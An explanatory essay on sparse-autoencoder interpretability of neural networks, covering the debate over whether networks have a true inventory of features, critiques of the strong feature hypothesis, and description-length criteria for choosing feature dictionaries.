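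The meta-SAE also used only the latents' directions, as Shi and colleagues note, so it can't show how the language model uses them. A direct test would replace the Einstein latent's contribution with the sum of its parts and check whether the model still recalls facts about Einstein. Without such a test, calling the latent divisible is a weak claim, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors. The network could treat Einstein as one unit whose direction lies near those for science and Germany only because later layers need that information.

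Completeness and atomicity conflict in SAEs because widening a dictionary adds information that the narrow one missed but also adds latents that combine existing ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary of atomic latents, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. They did not test very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

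### The case for a true inventory

Some researchers hope to list all of a network's features and use the list to check that the network is safe, for example that it will never lie. This assumes that a definite list exists.

SAEs can fail even when a correct set of features exists, so their failures don't refute the idea that a network has one. Splitting, absorption and hedging all occur on artificial data whose features researchers chose themselves. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. The latents that recur across seeds are evidence for a correct set, because they also account for most of the reconstruction and largely disappear when the network is untrained.

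If disagreement between SAE dictionaries shows only that SAEs are bad at finding the one correct set of features, then agreement between them isn't evidence that such a set exists, unless there is another reason to trust SAEs. The best such reasons come from small networks, such as those trained on modular addition, where theory predicted which frequencies a network would learn. Nobody has a comparable theory for a large language model.

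### The strong feature hypothesis and its critics

The essay that introduced the loop counter, by a Google DeepMind researcher, calls the assumption behind such lists the *strong feature hypothesis*. It separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some properties as directions, which the essay describes as well supported. The strong claim is that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with one meaning that people can understand in isolation. The essay gives several reasons to doubt the strong claim.

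The essay questions whether the world divides naturally into basic concepts for a network to copy. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be a basic concept or a special kind of dog. A defender of a single correct set of features can reply that the division depends on the network, not the world. If one direction represents all dogs and intervening on it affects every breed alike, the network has a dog unit, even if people can name many breeds. This reply turns a question about concepts into one about the network, but it gives up the assumption that the network's units will match human concepts.

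Making a sparse autoencoder (SAE) wider doesn't reveal a natural number of features, because an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to each data point. The essay compares this to Borges's character Funes, who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system. This shows that a larger set of features isn't better just because it is larger. There could still be one correct finite set, but anyone who believes in one needs a criterion other than reconstruction for deciding when to stop adding features.

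The essay also holds that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, which may change with context. But a unit can have different effects in different contexts without changing its meaning, just as learning that it is raining leads one person to take an umbrella and another to cancel a picnic. To show that the meaning itself varies, a researcher would have to find that later layers treat the same activation as information about different things.

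The most serious objection concerns knowledge that no unit represents. The essay, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge *tacit*. A bacterium behaves as if it pursued reproductive success, but nothing inside it represents that goal. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many future positions favoured it. The decision is then represented somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not be.

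The chess example is weaker than it looks. AlphaZero's search runs the network repeatedly, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations of a network from explanations of a larger system that uses it. Even by the essay's own account, a literal tree search inside a language model's weights would be surprising. The bacterium example is harder to answer. A defender can correctly say that the network's weights and features together contain all its knowledge, but this concedes that the list of features alone is not a complete description. That matters for safety because a list without a feature for deception would not show that the model can't deceive, since deceptive behaviour could result from many ordinary features working together.

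The essay accepts that finding explicit representations is useful for discovering worrying behaviour. Its objection is to using a catalogue as a guarantee.

### The shortest description

Another view sets aside the search for a true list and asks which description is best. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. If each active latent's magnitude takes B bits and the dictionary has D latents, one token takes at most about

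L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the description must name each active latent as well as give its magnitude. Wide dictionaries lower L0 but make each name longer. For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per magnitude, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

The formula also gives a reason not to assign one latent to every possible text. Naming one text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, which is 7 times 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and its reconstruction is imperfect while the other two are exact. The count also leaves out the dictionary, which would be impossibly large with one latent per text.

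Description length also gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B are each on for 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or three latents that are never on together: A alone, B alone, and both. The split dictionary always has the lower L0, so a sparsity criterion always chooses it. Counting the bits needed to say which latents are on gives a different answer:

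| Tokens with both A and B | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting becomes worthwhile once the two properties occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, so the rule keeps independent properties separate and merges those that usually occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The latents looked like whole memorised digits in the SAEs with the fewest active latents, and like small fragments in those with the most. In the SAE with the shortest description, they looked like strokes that could appear in several digits, which is the decomposition a person would probably choose.

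The criterion can fail on the kind of example that motivated it. Suppose every image shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, with all nine combinations equally common. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, are each on for a third of the images, and describing them one at a time takes 6 × 0.92 = 5.5 bits. Nine latents, one for each combination, are each on for a ninth of the images and take 9 × 0.50 = 4.5 bits, so the combinations give the shorter description.

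A better code removes this advantage. If the description states which of three colours and which of three shapes an image has, it takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.2 bits, the same as naming one of nine combinations. The six-latent dictionary is then preferable because it is smaller. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend matching codes to the structure of the data, for example by sending "bird" only when "animal" is on. But this requires the researcher to already know the structure that the criterion is being used to find.

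The dictionaries differ more clearly in what they can predict, because only the property latents can describe a combination missing from the training images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use *fruitfulness* to mean an explanation's success on data that was unavailable when it was made. They treat fruitfulness and simplicity as separate reasons to prefer an explanation. They also distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of entities, the number of bits and the length of the shortest program.

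Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that compressing something doesn't by itself explain it, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each latent separately and combine the results. Describing activations briefly also differs from describing what the network does with them, because a direction that varies a lot takes many bits to describe even if later layers don't use it. Their method can allow for this by limiting the error in the network's predictions instead of in its activations.

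The best description depends on how much error the researcher permits, and two people with different purposes may rightly choose different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds. They treat an SAE's latents as a useful decomposition, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts and goals, but they don't think usefulness alone makes an explanation acceptable. They argue that a network that generalises contains a structure of its own, and that an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This standard can settle some disputes. They cite a case in which two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model on the same algorithmic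 task. If the mechanisms imply different intermediate steps, a researcher can measure the activations to see which steps occur.

Two dictionaries can divide the same circle into latents at different angles, yet both match the activations at every layer and predict the same result for every intervention. No measurement of the network could then show that one division is more correct than the other, so a researcher can attribute the circle to the network but not a particular way of dividing it.
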